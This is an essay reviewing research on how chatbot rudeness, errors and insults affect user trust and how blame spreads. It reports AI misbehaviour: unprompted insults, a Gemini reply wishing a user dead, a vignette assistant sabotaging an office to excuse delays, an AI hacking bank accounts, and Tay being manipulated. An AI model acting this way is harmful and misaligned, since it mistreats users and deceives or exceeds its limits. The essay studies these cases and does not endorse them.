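Some earlier studies that Cox and colleagues review suggest that less gentle machines have advantages. In a study by Rea and colleagues, people exercised harder with an impolite robot coach and sometimes found the polite one insincere. Metzger and colleagues found that people trusted chatbots with a more authoritative style more. Curtness may therefore sometimes raise trust by making a machine sound confident. An insult seems unlikely to do the same, except perhaps for users who have asked for a harsh coach.

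### Good will and ability

When an assistant makes an error, users have reason to doubt its ability. An insult mainly gives them reason to doubt its good will, so they may wonder whether the assistant will take care with their data or warn them about a risk.

These judgements are harder to separate in practice. Parasuraman and Miller give the example of early collision-warning systems in airliners, which pilots tended to ignore because they gave many false alarms. A junior colleague who kept raising false alarms would seem both unreliable and inconsiderate.

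*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a chatbot's warmth or competence matters more to trust. In one part of the experiment, 58 people talked to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 whose warmth and competence were each set to low, medium or high. Each person tried all nine combinations and rated them from 1 to 7. Trust rose by 2.31 points between the lowest and highest levels of competence, but by only 0.60 between the lowest and highest levels of warmth.

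A stronger manipulation doesn't explain why competence affected trust more than warmth did. Changing the chatbot's competence moved ratings of its competence by 2.97 points, and changing its warmth moved ratings of its warmth by 2.83. Dividing the effects on trust by these figures gives about 0.78 points of trust for each point of perceived competence and 0.21 for each point of perceived warmth. The figure for warmth may still be too high, because the model's instructions listed trustworthiness and sincerity among the traits of a warm person.

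The chatbot's warmth and competence also affected how people rated the other quality. Low warmth reduced ratings of competence by 0.40 points compared with high warmth. Low competence had a larger effect, reducing ratings of warmth by 0.86 points. Yuanbao's refusal to debug its user's code may therefore have made it seem less well-meaning even without the insult.

Warmth made about the same difference to trust whether the chatbot was competent or not. The experiment found no sign that users excuse coldness in a competent assistant, or that friendliness matters only when the answers are good. Maximum warmth could make up for about a quarter of the difference in trust scores between the least and the most competent chatbot. This is compatible with the flight simulator experiment, where politeness had to make up for a much smaller gap.

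The chatbots behind these results were unfriendly at worst, so an insult might damage trust more than the results suggest. Trust rose by 0.60 points from low to high warmth, and 0.54 of that came between low and medium. If the curve keeps getting steeper below "low", open contempt would reduce trust far more than coldness does. But nobody has measured that part of the curve, and the participants, whose average age was about 21, may not react as older customers do.

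### A polite failure as a yardstick

An ordinary failure can do a lot of harm by itself. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, asked 257 people in the UK to get help with three tasks from the chatbot of an invented bank. Every task went well for some participants, but for others the chatbot failed to understand one task, asked them to rephrase it and then gave up. It apologised in all three of those messages, so participants were not reacting to rudeness.

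The next table gives their average trust in the chatbot at the end, on a scale from 1 to 7. High-stakes tasks included asking about an unknown transaction, and low-stakes ones included scheduling a payment.

| Task that failed | High-stakes tasks | Low-stakes tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| First | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Second | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Third | 3.3 | 3.7 |

One failure in three reduced trust by about 0.85 points if it came first and 1.7 points if it came last. The stakes made no significant difference. This may be because the bank was fictional and nobody's money was at risk, so the result might not hold for someone who has really lost a card in a cash machine.

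Apologies didn't prevent the loss, and they may have been unwelcome. Bowman and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study by Lee and colleagues in which a polite virtual assistant improved people's experience when things went normally but worsened it when something failed. A person waiting for help may see politeness as a delay.

The table below compares this failure with the effects of manners. The figures for Kadambi and colleagues are upper limits because they come from the published standard errors and leave out how much people differ in their general level of trust.

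| Experiment | Comparison | Outcome | Difference (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludlage | Insulting v. friendly chatbot | Negative emotion | 1.0 |
| Bowman and colleagues | Curt v. warm chatbot | Trust | 0.6 |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Low v. high warmth | Trust | At most 0.45 |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Low v. high competence | Trust | At most 1.7 |
| Følstad and colleagues | First task failed v. none | Trust | 0.6 to 0.7 |
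| Følstad and colleagues | Last task failed v. none | Trust | 1.3 |

Even when a machine doesn't insult people, its manners seem to affect trust in it more than uncivil comments affect trust in their host. A fair guess for the effect of uncivil comments was 0.2 to 0.3. The method may explain part of the difference. In both chatbot experiments that varied friendliness and measured trust, every participant tried every version, and people who can compare a cold chatbot with a warm one may exaggerate the difference between them.

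No row in the table covers both insults and trust. Marketing researchers have studied rude machines. *Did that robot just say that?*, for example, examines incivility in service experiences, but a hotel robot is quite different from a phone assistant.

In a suitable experiment, everyone would ask an assistant to fix the same piece of code. Half would get a correct fix and half a faulty one, and within each half the assistant would either reply politely or add an insult. Researchers would then measure perceived ability, good will and integrity separately, and let people choose whether to use the same assistant for a second task that paid them for a correct result. With about 175 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could reliably detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations for correct and faulty answers separately. A fifth group could read the insulting exchange as a screenshot,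 which would help show how much of the harm depends on being the target.

Ethics may be one reason for the gap. Researchers can more easily justify exposing participants to four minutes of sarcasm, followed by an explanation, than to hateful abuse, so experiments will probably never cover the worst replies that deployed assistants produce.

### Recovery after a bad exchange

After each task, Følstad and colleagues also asked people whether they could rely on the chatbot for that task. Ratings fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 out of 7 after the failure, then rose to between 5.0 and 6.1 after the next success. The researchers call this a bounce-back effect.

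The difference between the two ratings is less impressive than it sounds, because they concern different tasks. People who gave the chatbot 1 for scheduled payments and 6 for loan rates hadn't necessarily changed their minds. The first rating was almost bound to be low, since the chatbot had given them no answer to rely on.

The ratings of overall trust are a better guide to recovery. Trust ended about 1.7 points below normal when no success followed the failure, 1.35 points below when one did, and 0.85 points below when two did. Two successes therefore seem to repair about half the damage. Time may also have helped, because people whose last task failed gave their ratings right after it, while they were probably still annoyed.

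Mood recovered more completely than trust. People whose first, high-stakes task failed rated how pleasant they felt on a nine-point scale. Their average rating fell from 6.88 to 4.64, returned to 7.00 after the next task and finished at 6.85, but their overall trust was 0.8 points lower than that of people who had seen no failure. Someone can stop being upset with a chatbot and still rely on it less, which is another reason not to treat the emotions in the Leiden experiment as a measure of trust.

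The participants also had to carry on because they were in a paid study. A real customer whose first question fails may close the chat and phone the bank. The recovery in this experiment is therefore probably the most a company could expect.

Companies can also try to repair trust directly. Omodara (2025), in *Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search*, reports three experiments with a financial chatbot that gave wrong facts, misunderstood questions or replied late. The thesis compares apologies, compensation and explanations, and finds that empathy and personalised content protect trust against minor failures. It also describes a model that predicts the best repair strategy for a user from their personality, with 73.4% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if one strategy worked best for 70% of people, recommending it to everyone would do almost as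 well.

Other studies of repair measure related outcomes. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) randomly divided 120 people into three groups to study how a social chatbot's corrections of its own mistakes affect its credibility. In *Polite or playful?*, Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran three vignette experiments on whether a service robot should apologise politely or with a joke, and measured how much people would complain to others.

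These methods suit errors better than insults. A chatbot can replace a wrong date with the right one, but an insult has no correct version. Later successes may also help less after an insult. If a chatbot fails a question about payments but then handles questions about loans well, a customer can decide to rely on it only for loans. An unprovoked insult isn't tied to any subject, so the user can't avoid the next one by asking about something else. Enough polite replies might still restore trust.

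## Who is blamed for a bad reply and how far the blame spreads

Readers can blame a rude comment on the commenter, but the chatbot Yuanbao generated the insults itself, so users might put all the blame on the product and its maker.

In practice the contrast is less sharp, because an outside author only partly protects a host. In Wolfgang and Bhandari's experiment, incivility lowered the news source's credibility almost as much as the commenters'. People can also treat an AI as if it were an outsider. In 2020 Stanford Medical Center gave early Covid-19 vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, and its leaders blamed "very complex algorithms". According to *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks" and held signs that read "We don't trust them". They seem to have blamed both the algorithm and the people who used it.

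### Blaming the machine

People judge what software does as right or wrong. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, asked about seven incidents from the news, including one in which an AI beauty-contest judge picked mostly light-skinned winners. Participants who read a version with the moral violation thought the AI had acted more wrongly than those who read a version without it, but they didn't think worse of the organisation, the programmers or the users.

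That evidence suggests that the company behind a rude assistant might escape blame, but it may not apply to a reply like "Get lost", which few people would fail to recognise as an insult. Only 43.5% of the people who read about a violation were sure that one had occurred, and someone who is unsure has little reason to blame anyone beyond the machine.

People can also blame an AI more than its user. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a user asked an AI to make money and the AI did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI as more blameworthy than the user and as more of a cause of the harm. The Yuanbao case is similar in that, by the user's account, an innocent request produced a hostile reply. But participants rated only the AI and the user, so the experiment can't show how much they would have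 blamed a company.

People usually blame a machine less than a person for the same wrong. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that much of the earlier research found this. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) cite evidence that people feel less outrage at an AI that discriminates than at a human who does. They also cite an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, in which 513 people blamed an AI less than a person or a corporation for a decision that caused harm. In a study of 250 people by Qin, Zhou and Zhong, *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether minor or severe. Ludlage's rude chatbot seemed to upset people less than the same model posing as a human, though that difference wasn't clear.

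Self-driving cars are an exception. Manoli and colleagues cite several studies in which people blamed the car more than a human driver for a similar accident. People may expect a machine to drive better than a person, and they may also expect a commercial assistant to be more polite than a tired employee.

Even where people blame a machine less, they don't necessarily trust it more. They excuse machines partly because they think a machine has little control over what it does, which is a poor reason to rely on it.

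### What reaches the company

A brand suffers less after an algorithm's mistake than after an employee's, according to eight experiments in *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021). In a preliminary study, 403 people read about an invented investment firm. Some read that an error had lost customers' money, and others read only that the firm reduced its clients' risks. The table gives their average attitude to the firm, where a higher score is more favourable.

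| | No error | Error | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.55 | 4.55 | 1.00 |
| Human | 5.31 | 3.63 | 1.68 |

The algorithm's error did about 40% less damage than a financial manager's. It still lowered attitudes to the firm by a g of about 0.76, so people placed considerable blame on the firm.

In another of these experiments, an invented electronics retailer ran a Covid-19 appeal with an offensive headline that urged people to "Destroy the Chinese Virus". Some of the 157 participants read that algorithms had designed the advert, and others read that managers had. Everyone read that the retailer had apologised and changed the headline. They could then donate some of their $1.50 payment to the World Health Organization through the retailer. People who had read about the algorithms gave an average of 20.7 cents, and those who had read about the managers gave 7.8 cents (g = 0.38).

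People who had read about algorithms still thought a human at the company had helped cause the error. When the researchers asked how far a human there had caused it, this group averaged 5.81 out of 7, compared with 6.29 for people who had read about managers. The algorithm group apparently assumed that somebody at the company had set up the software or approved the advert.

A chatbot will probably get less of this leniency. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people responded more harshly to a brand when its algorithm was human-like or used machine learning, and when it did a subjective or interactive task. All four descriptions fit an assistant such as Yuanbao. In *Sorry, Siri*, Brooks reports Srinivasan's warning that a company takes a risk when it gives a program a name and a personality, as Apple did with Siri. But these experiments compared one kind of algorithm with another, so they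 don't show whether a chatty assistant's insult harms a company as much as an employee's would.

Joo tested whether people blame a company less when its AI seems human-like. In one study, 180 people each read about three incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that labelled a man's African American friends "gorillas". They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much of a mind the AI had, for example whether it could plan or feel emotions. For each extra point on the scale, people gave the AI 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 percentage points less.

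Some trade of this kind is unavoidable when the shares of blame must add up to a fixed total. Someone who raises the AI's share from 20% to 30% has to take ten points from the other parties, even if they are as angry with the company as before. Joo therefore had 163 other people rate each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. Some read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. Others read about a nameless program that did the same thing. The human details raised blame for the AI by about 0.7 points, but blame for the company didn't fall. If anything, the AI's human qualities were associated with slightly more blame for everyone else.

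The human details also made no difference to how much people liked or trusted the AI. This suggests that people can blame an AI more without trusting it less, although trust may already have been low because all the participants had read about wrongdoing.

In a final study, Joo returned to having people divide blame into shares that totalled 100%. The 101 participants judged a case in which an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The company's share was again smaller when the AI had a name and a hobby, by about a third of a standard deviation. This evidence is weak, because Joo used a one-sided test (p = .045) and the usual two-sided test would not have been significant. The company still received more blame than the AI.

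These results are compatible with those of Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi if the total blame can grow. People may blame a human-like AI without becoming less annoyed with the company. Manoli and colleagues also cite two studies of service robots in which people blamed the company more than the robot for a mistake. A company therefore shouldn't expect to avoid blame by presenting its assistant as a character.

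### When the machine can't take the blame

Tencent can describe an insult as an anomaly in the model's output, but the model can't pay compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how people reassign an AI's share of the blame once they learn that it has to go to someone else. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI deleting a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer (the company that offers it). About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the blame again.

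Three jurors who had started with the same division, in a case about a leaked manuscript, responded differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second division | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second division | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Juror B scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. Juror C blamed the victim and the user more than before, and the deployer less. In 71 of the 97 divisions of fault that had given the AI some blame (73%), at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. That figure includes jurors like B, who may only have been making the shares add up. In 26 of the 95 cases where the comparison was possible (27%), the victim or the user received a larger share than proportional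 scaling would have given them.

When a chatbot insults someone, the victim is the user. People who think a machine can't be at fault, and who are reluctant to blame the company, can blame only the user. They might suspect that the user provoked the reply, which is perhaps why the Yuanbao user stressed that the prompts contained nothing offensive.

Nguyen and colleagues set out two legal arguments for making the deployer answer for everything its AI does:

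- If an AI is like an employee, its deployer should bear its share of the fault, as employers generally do for their staff. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%.
- If an AI is like a product, its maker may have to pay for the harm even without having been careless. The European Union will apply this rule to AI products released from 9 December 2026. The usual justification is that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers.

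The cases in the experiment involved lost data, fraud and bad health advice, whereas hardly anyone will sue over a rude reply such as "Get lost". But the jurors' answers show that people don't automatically shift blame from an AI to the company behind it, even after learning that the AI can't be responsible.

Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in these cases. Blame had a correlation of 0.12 with how far jurors thought those systems could plan and control themselves, and 0.11 with how far they thought the systems could feel. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Joo's correlations were above 0.36, probably because Joo asked about the AI in the story. How human a particular assistant seems may matter more than what someone thinks about AI in general.

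### From one chatbot to all AI

Manoli and colleagues tested how far a judgement of one AI spreads to others. They ran two vignette experiments, in which people read about an event and judged it, and preregistered their hypotheses and methods for both.

In Study 1, 720 Americans read about an assistant that did calculations, looked up information and wrote summaries in an office with an important deadline. The assistant was either an AI chatbot or a human. In one version, it downloaded malicious software onto the company's equipment so it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its coworkers' work, and many employees were scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, it followed standard procedure to download specialised software, and work went on as usual.

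Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act immorally, for example by doing something illegal after an authority figure told it not to. They also rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, depending on which they had read about.

In Study 2, 684 people read the same story, but the assistant had a name, Ezal, which the researchers chose because it sounded neither very human nor very artificial. This time every participant rated both "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table shows average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how likely each was to act immorally. For the groups in Study 2, it shows how people who had read about an AI rated AIs and how people who had read about a human rated humans.

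| Study | Rated | After the neutral act | After the sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| 1 | The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| 1 | Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| 1 | Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| 2 | Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| 2 | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
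| 2 | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In Study 1, a single chatbot's sabotage made people think worse of chatbot assistants in general (g of about 0.9). The equivalent effect for human assistants was somewhat smaller, but the difference wasn't significant (p = .07). Study 1 is therefore good evidence that blame spreads from one chatbot to others, but not that it spreads further among chatbots than among human assistants.

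The paper also reports that in Study 1 ratings of the individual assistant rose more for the chatbot than for the human. Its published averages show the opposite, a rise of 1.90 for the chatbot and 2.63 for the human. If the averages are right, people judged the human saboteur more harshly, which agrees with most research on blame.

In Study 2, the AI's sabotage made people think less of all AIs, consider them less likely to act morally, and believe they deserved less moral concern. The human's sabotage had no detectable effect on the same three views of all humans. This difference is the double standard in the paper's title.

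People's opinion of AIs changed more easily than their opinion of humans, but it didn't end up lower, although the phrase suggests it did. Even after reading about the sabotage, people rated AIs as less likely to act immorally (3.61) than readers of the neutral story rated humans (4.05).

Comparing all AIs with all humans isn't quite fair either, because people have met hundreds of other people and heard of both saints and murderers, so one bad office assistant tells them almost nothing about humanity. Blame did spread among humans in Study 1, where the human category was narrower and less familiar. Study 2 added the name, widened the groups and had participants answer questions about both groups at once, so it can't show which change stopped the spread among humans. As people get to know more AI systems, one bad assistant may affect their view of the rest less.

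The experiments have other limits as evidence about rude chatbots. Deliberate sabotage is much worse than an insult. Participants gave their ratings straight after reading the story. The researchers excluded 16% of their recruits from Study 1 and 21% from Study 2, mostly for failing comprehension checks. They measured expectations of immoral behaviour, which are related to trust in good will and integrity, but not trust itself. They also didn't ask what people thought of the company that made the chatbot.

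### Errors that spread

People also generalise from an AI's mistakes. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 people, on failures in government services. In one, people read a news story in which either an algorithm or a person had cut a disabled Arkansas woman's state home care from 56 hours a week to 32. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (g = 0.36). The difference was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked in technology.

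Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference and attribute it to people thinking that algorithms are all much the same. In a study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms doing this kind of work as more alike (5.60) than people doing it (4.46). In another study, some participants read that different states' algorithms had very little in common because different contractors had trained them. These participants expected the second algorithm to fail only slightly more often than a person (4.64 against 4.45). Transference also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help.

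Unlike the experiments by Manoli and colleagues, these studies had no neutral story for comparison, because all the participants read about a failure. They might have expected Kentucky's algorithm to make mistakes whatever had happened in Arkansas. The study about different contractors is evidence against this, because a general distrust of algorithms shouldn't vanish when people learn that algorithms differ. But that study told participants that the algorithms were unlikely to resemble one another, which almost told them how to answer.

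Longoni and colleagues measured trust in one study, in which 200 people read that either an algorithm or a person working for a police department had failed to monitor and prevent child abuse. They then rated their trust in a different police department, in another state, that used an algorithm or a person for the same job. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the department with the algorithm and 4.02 for the one with the person. The difference is very large (g = 1.1), but without a neutral story for comparison, we can't tell how much of it came from the failure, since many people would be uneasy about leaving child protection to an algorithm anyway.

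Another study compared algorithms with brands in a sample of 299 people. After one algorithm failed, people rated another algorithm's chance of failing at 5.14. After one brand failed, they rated another brand's chance at 4.21, about the same as their rating for a person after someone else had failed (4.46). If this applies to chatbots, a headline about "an AI" insulting a user would harm rival assistants more than a headline about Tencent insulting a user. Longoni and colleagues think this transference from one algorithm to another probably extends to customer service chatbots, but they didn't test any.

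*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern but explains it differently. In four experiments, people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one, apparently because they thought of AI as inflexible and unable to learn from mistakes.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If people think all AI is alike, a rival company should explain how its assistant differs from the one in the news. If people think AI can't learn, the company responsible should show that it has corrected the fault. But advertising an assistant's ability to learn could make people blame the company more for later errors, because Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people judged brands more harshly for the errors of machine-learning algorithms.

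It is sometimes reasonable to generalise from one system to another. Longoni and colleagues point out that government algorithms come from many different developers and are unlikely to resemble each other much. But chatbots with different names can be more closely related. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so a fault in one company's model could appear in another company's product.

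### Following one insult

If Yuanbao replies "Can't you debug it yourself?" to a user who has politely asked for help, the user could think badly of the reply, the assistant, its maker Tencent, other chatbots or AI in general. The next table gives the closest experimental result for each judgement, but only the first result comes from people a chatbot had insulted.

| Judgement | What went wrong in the experiment | Result |
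|---|---|---|
| The reply is offensive | A chatbot was sarcastic and dismissive | More negative emotion (Ludlage, g = 1.0) |
| Yuanbao behaves badly | A chatbot sabotaged an office | Expected immorality rose by 1.90 points (Manoli and colleagues) |
| Tencent deserves a worse reputation | An algorithm lost customers' money | Attitude to the firm fell by 1.00 point (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi) |
| Other chatbots behave badly | A chatbot sabotaged an office | Expected immorality rose by 1.19 points (Manoli and colleagues) |
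| AI in general behaves badly | An AI called Ezal sabotaged an office | Expected immorality rose by 1.10 points (Manoli and colleagues) |

The sabotage results give a rough idea of how much blame weakens as it spreads. Ratings of chatbot assistants in general rose 63% as much as ratings of the chatbot itself, and ratings of all AIs rose 39% as much as ratings of Ezal. If an insult made someone rate Yuanbao half a point more likely to behave badly, the same proportions would add about 0.3 points for other chatbots and 0.2 for AI in general. Blame for Tencent can't be estimated this way because the experiments on companies used different scales.

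The proportions could easily be different for an insult, because sabotage takes planning, whereas a single rude line can look like a glitch. Users who believe Tencent's explanation that the reply was an anomaly would not blame it on an ill nature that other chatbots might share. But people also generalise from errors, so those users might start checking the code that other assistants write more carefully.

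## Rude replies that users requested or provoked

A chatbot user may be partly responsible for a rude reply, because it responds to what they wrote, whereas a newspaper reader has little control over which comments appear under an article. Someone who has just sworn at a chatbot or asked it for an insult has less reason to blame the product than the coder whom Yuanbao told to get lost.

### Unprompted, mirrored and ordered insults

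By the coder's account, Yuanbao's insults were unprompted. An assistant can also mirror hostility already in the conversation. According to Desmarais (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT 4.0 the latest human message in each of five escalating disputes and asked it for the most plausible response. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* reports that ChatGPT often replied with sarcasm and moved on to insults, swear words and threats as the disputes progressed. Several of its replies were ruder than those of the people in the original quarrels. However, the researchers had asked for a plausible line in a quarrel, which will often be an insult, so the study is weaker evidence that ChatGPT would swear at a user who swore at it while asking for help.

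Some users ask chatbots to insult them. In December 2026, people were asking ChatGPT to "roast" them, or mock them for fun, based on their earlier conversations. *ChatGPT Roast Trend* (Kumar, 2026) describes jokes about users' careers, daily habits and relationships, which people enjoyed enough to share as screenshots. An insult that the user requested is almost no evidence about the assistant's good will. It could still reduce trust by reminding the user how much the company has stored, for example with a joke about last spring's money problems.

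ChatGPT's burst of swearing in August 2026 is harder to classify. Barlow, whose TechRadar article complained that ChatGPT had introduced the f-word, had already typed "God damn" in the same chat, so the model may have been matching Barlow's tone and gone further. Other examples look less like mirroring, such as a recipe mentioned in Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which had an expletive in the quantity of sliced green onions. A screenshot of a recipe doesn't show what the user had typed earlier, but the timing suggests that users didn't provoke the swearing. It began around when OpenAI changed the default model for free users from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Luna, and it's unlikely that thousands of users became ruder in the same week. OpenAI declined to comment.

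LampLighter (2026) reports in *Newer AI Models Swear Like Sailors, Study Finds* that the benchmarking firm Vals also found that newer models swear more than older ones, especially when they struggle with a hard task. If so, some of the profanity is unrelated to what the user said. It also isn't an insult, and users may find it funny or unprofessional without feeling attacked.

People who didn't provoke a rude reply may still read it. In 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay (not the hiker of the same name in Joo's experiment). It was meant to learn from feedback, and *Personalized Chatbot Trustworthiness Ratings* (2020) describes how users manipulated it into extreme replies. Other people on Twitter could see those replies without seeing what had led to them. Similarly, people who see a screenshot of a roast may not know that the user asked for it if the request is cropped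 out.

### How often users are rude first

When Google's Gemini insulted a user and wished them dead, the press covered it. Копылова points out in *Почему мы унижаем чат-ботов и чем это опасно для нас самих* that nobody writes news stories about users cursing at chatbots, because it happens all the time.

The most widely reported figure comes from the company Searchable, which found that 33% of American users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year. It also found that 19.1 of every 10,000 words users typed or said were derogatory, or about one in 520. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* quotes both findings. Searchable counted words in real conversations, though some coverage calls this a survey. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian report, gives the sample as 8 million messages from September 2025 to September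 2026, which users had shared voluntarily.

Message logs are better evidence than people's memories of how they behaved, but people who agree to share their messages may be unusual, and may be more careful about what they type. A count of swear words also includes those aimed at something other than the chatbot, as in "this damn printer".

Survey results vary somewhat. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a Tidio survey in which most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once. This is compatible with Searchable's figure of a third, since "at least once" covers more than one year. In Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, a survey of 2,000 people, 27% agreed that it was fine to be rude to AI because it has no feelings. Men were more likely than women to think rudeness or swearing was acceptable (34% against 20%).

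In a Taiwanese report, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, 葉 (2026) writes that 52% of the abusive messages in Searchable's data came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, misunderstood a request, or given a wrong or invented answer. So an assistant that mirrors a user's swearing has often made the first mistake. The user may then remember a product that failed and was rude about it, even though the user swore first.

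Searchable also compared the outcomes of calm and abusive complaints, but reports of its results conflict. According to 24 Канал, chatbots had resolved 31% of complaints with swearing and 41% of calm ones by the end of the conversation, and had left 35% of those with swearing and 24% of the calm ones uncorrected. 葉 reports that chatbots resolved 24% of complaints with insults and 35% of those without. 葉's figures look like a mix-up, because 24 Канал gives the same two numbers, in the opposite order, as the shares left uncorrected.

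Whichever figures are right, they don't show that swearing makes chatbots less helpful. People probably swear more after a chatbot has repeatedly failed to solve a problem, and those are the problems it is least likely to solve on the next attempt. In a small Penn State experiment described in Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, rude prompts made ChatGPT 4o slightly more accurate, though the researchers thought that more advanced models might not be affected by tone.

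Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models. CubicleZombie (2026) notes in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* that ordinary frustration, criticism and adversarial testing remain acceptable. The company's stated reason is uncertainty about whether AI could be conscious, not the effect on users' trust. Most of the swearing that Searchable counted followed a wrong answer, so it would presumably qualify as frustration.

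### The user's share of the blame

People seem likely to excuse an assistant for an insult the user asked for. Nobody seems to have tested this by measuring how people divide the blame for a toxic reply between the user who prompted it and the company that built the assistant. Jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues sometimes shifted an AI's share of the fault to the user or the victim, but nobody in those cases had asked the AI for a harmful reply.

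The closest evidence is about refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people judged how ethically appropriate a chatbot's responses were to requests it might have reason to refuse. How the chatbot responded explained 21.9% of the variance in these judgements (η²), and the user's intent explained 0.04%. If people judge insults the same way, a user's request for an insult would do little to make it seem appropriate.

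This may not apply here. Each factor's share depends on how strongly the experiment varied it, and outright refusal is obviously different from compliance. People can also find a reply inappropriate and still think the user was mostly responsible for it. A direct test would show all participants the same insulting reply after a polite question, an insult from the user or a request for a roast. Participants would separately rate how much the user, the assistant and the company were at fault.

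### Users who go looking for problems

Some people provoke a chatbot to find out whether they can trust it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. The researchers supplied a tool for this, but participants could ask whatever they liked and flag anything that seemed wrong to them. Participants held 551 conversations in total.

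In the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, participants mostly tested topics from their everyday use of chatbots. They tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, and could easily miss subtler ones, such as implicit social bias. They often did not find the problems they had expected.

On average, participants thought the chatbot was more trustworthy after probing it than before, whether or not they had found a problem. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

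For someone who found nothing, a small rise in trust is reasonable, but it should depend on how good the test was. Suppose a person thinks there is a probability p that the chatbot is biased, and their questions would expose a biased chatbot with probability d but never wrongly accuse a fair one. After finding nothing, the probability of bias should be

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is biased. If the user's questions would catch a biased chatbot nine times in ten, a clean result should cut that estimate to about 9%. If they would catch it only two times in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. Tolsdorf and colleagues think that ordinary users are poorly equipped to find such faults. If so, most users are nearer the second case, and a clean result should not raise their trust much.

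The rise in trust among people who did find a problem needs another explanation. The researchers suggest that people judge trustworthiness by surface cues, especially how well the chatbot performs and how useful it is. Someone might flag a slanted answer about politics and still be impressed by six good answers about other things. Their trust in the chatbot's ability may then rise more than their trust in its integrity falls.

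Some of the rise could also be regression to the mean. The most trusting people flagged fewer problems, so those who found one probably started with lower ratings on average. Unusually low first ratings tend to be followed by higher ones even when nothing has changed. A comparison group that chatted about recipes for the same amount of time would show how much of the increase came from probing.

This result is very different from the one for the fictional bank's chatbot, where a single failure lowered trust. The bank's customers needed an answer and didn't get one, whereas Tolsdorf's participants were looking for faults and may even have felt successful when they found one. A rude reply probably damages trust less when the user was trying to provoke it than when they were trying to complete a task, although Tolsdorf's participants were looking mainly for bias and dangerous advice, not insults.

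### The cost of refusing

A company worried about toxic replies could make its assistant refuse more requests, including requests for a roast. Users dislike that too. Pasch (2025) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. As Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, reports, refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's chance of winning from 36% to 8%. (Ordinary answers probably win less than half the time because voters can also declare a tie.)

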